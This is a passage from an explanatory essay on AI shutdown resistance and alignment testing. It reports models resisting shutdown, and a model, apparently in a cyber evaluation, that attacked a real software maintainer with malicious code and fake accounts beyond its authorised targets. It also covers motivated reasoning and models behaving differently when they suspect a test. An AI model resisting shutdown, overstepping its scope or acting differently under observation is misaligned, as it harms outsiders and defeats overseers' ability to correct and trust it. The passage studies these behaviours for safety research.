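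The DeepMind team accepted that its results are consistent with a mild preference for staying on. Such a preference would be hard to detect in a softmax policy, for example. Suppose that β = 1, that finishing the task makes resisting worth 2 points more than complying, and that a clear override subtracts 10 points from the value of resisting. The chance of resistance is then 1/(1 + e⁸), or 0.03%. Adding a preference for staying on worth 1 point raises it to 0.09%. In 1,000 runs, an observer would see no resistance 72% of the time without the preference and 40% of the time with it, so the absence of resistance is only weak evidence that the model lacks the preference.

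If the model instead had no task to finish and no instruction to stay on or shut down, the same preference would raise the chance of staying on from 50% to 73%, and a hundred runs would usually be enough to detect it. The last row of the table comes close to this test, but the model still had an instruction to shut down.

Researchers also disagree about whether self-preservation is the right thing to look for. Many goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without valuing its own survival. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means. A model that resists shutdown for this reason intends to stay on, as Ward and colleagues define intention, just as their robot intends to get beans so that it can fetch coffee.

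One of the DeepMind researchers argued that a model would produce these results if it simply followed instructions and noticed that shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. A critic replied that the noticing is what is worrying. The critic argued that Gemini recognised that avoiding shutdown would help, but gave more weight to an explicit order. A model that reasons this way could work out again in every new conversation that staying on is useful, without having any lasting goal.

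Both accounts fit every row of the table, but they have different implications for safety. If written instructions reliably override everything else, operators can add a rule for each session that takes priority over the task. The DeepMind researcher considered this a large part of making such models safe. The critic doubted that anyone could write rules for every harmful shortcut a model might find, since a rule about shutdown wouldn't prevent other shortcuts. Testing this would require a task with a harmful shortcut that the instructions don't mention.

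### An attack on a real person

Something close to that test happened by accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well models could break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

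UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so the obvious explanation is that it mistook real people for characters in the exercise. If so, telling it that they were real should have made it stop.

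Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "personas". They added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times for each of nine levels of clarification.

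Once the researchers had added about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with malicious code. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

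### Which explanations survive

These results weaken the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. They don't refute it, because the researchers asked their questions separately from the task, and the model may have reasoned differently during it. Even with all 16 clarifications, as the attack went on, Mythos 5 stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated.

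Mythos 5 had little reason to think the maintainer was connected to the exercise. The researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 5, to judge what Mythos 5 had observed during these 25 runs. The observations counted against a connection in 18 runs, supported one in a single run, and were neutral in the other six.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged project, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was artificial. If these had been honest mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated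 reasoning", in which a conclusion's usefulness for the task affects whether the model reaches it.

A simple desire to finish the task doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour either. One of the 16 clarifications was that the attack would not lead to the protected data. A model that believed this and cared only about its task would have tried something else. Mythos 5 instead became more likely to state that the attack was helping. A desire to finish the task therefore explains its behaviour only if that desire also distorted its judgement of which actions would help.

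Unclear instructions may have contributed to the original incident, but they can't easily explain the replays, in which the summary stated that the maintainer was out of scope. The direct order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, a much larger effect than supplying facts had, however many were given. This is also evidence against the model having a strong desire to hurt the maintainer. Both sides of the shutdown dispute can find support in these results, because an explicit order usually controlled the model, but without one it chose a harmful shortcut that nobody had thought to forbid.

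Mythos 5 might also have been following its own notes, because each summary listed next steps for the attack. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model starts with a record of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, and measured how often it then attacked an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did.

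| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
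| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. A policy graph would have no edge for the attack for either model, just as the traffic-light agent's graph has no edge for going up on red or yellow. But if the attack became easier, GPT-5.5 might well attempt it, while Opus 5.5 would still have the same reason to refrain. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

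### When "being tested" is part of the state

A model may refrain from resisting shutdown partly because it suspects that someone is testing it. The effect of such a suspicion depends on what the model thinks the test is. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will overestimate the danger. But a model that suspects a test of its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, may behave better than usual, so that the test underestimates the danger.

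Both problems affected the AISI experiments. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a real maintainer, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but it recognised the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked.

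Anthropic's later models attacked much less, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models attacked less because training had given them better aims or because they had become better at recognising tests. Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it did not would help, but a model may suspect a test without writing this down.

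There may also be very few runs to compare in which the model doesn't suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only about 12 of 300 runs would show no sign of suspicion. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

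Suspicion affects the shutdown experiments too, and there it could increase resistance. Gemini often wrote that the setup might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths problems despite the shutdown notice. If it resisted because it thought it was solving a puzzle, its resistance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real operator trying to switch it off.

A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is not a good reason to ignore its bad behaviour. Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its model reasoned that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, which consisted of real work. At that rate, the model might treat real consequences as imaginary in about 7,600 of every million sessions.

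### What passing a test can establish

If a model can respond to signs of testing, more tests may not reveal its goals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a formal argument about identifiability, similar to the one about rewards in the corridor. He writes the model's policy as

π_θ(a | h, z)

where θ is a hypothesis about the model's aims, h is the conversation so far, and z is any further information the model has when it acts. The model is *evaluation-aware* if its choices depend on a z that is correlated with the test. It doesn't need to know for certain that it is in one. A characteristic style of question or an unusually tidy set of files could be enough.

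Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a test if they give every possible set of results D the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D

Suppose one model always allows shutdown, while another allows it only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, both are certain to comply each time, so passing any number of tests leaves an observer's odds on which of the two a model is unchanged. Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing shows that a model has one of the policies that comply under the test conditions, but doesn't identify which one.

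The argument assumes that the observer has only a finite set of tests and sees only behaviour. It also assumes that the model receives some sign that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and can act differently in response, and that the observer has no other grounds for excluding models that do this. A different prior wouldn't make the two hypotheses distinguishable, but it could make the conditional one too improbable to worry about.

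The second model also has to recognise nearly every test for the two models to look the same. If it missed 4% of tests and resisted in each of those, it would have a 98% chance of resisting at least once in 100 independent tests. It could avoid this by complying whenever it had any doubt, but it would then also comply during any ordinary use that looked like a test. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 isn't comparable, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour.

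To show that such a policy can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to behave differently depending on how its instructions described the situation. The model complied perfectly when the instructions contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but less consistently when they indicated one indirectly. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a model, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim to have found deceptive intent.

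His argument covers both models that respond to signs of testing on purpose and models that only picked up a pattern in training, since the two can behave identically in the tests. They might behave very differently elsewhere. A model that hides an aim would probably pursue it consistently once it was confident that nobody was testing it, while a model with a fragile habit might become unreliable.

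If a model resists shutdown even once despite a clear override, that refutes the hypothesis that it always obeys overrides, however many tests it has passed. Santos-Grueiro argues that observers need evidence beyond the model's inputs and outputs to distinguish the remaining hypotheses, such as the kind of internal evidence that revealed the maze agent's interest in cheese. Observers could also hide the signs of testing, for example by replaying records of ordinary use, but they would have to find those signs first.
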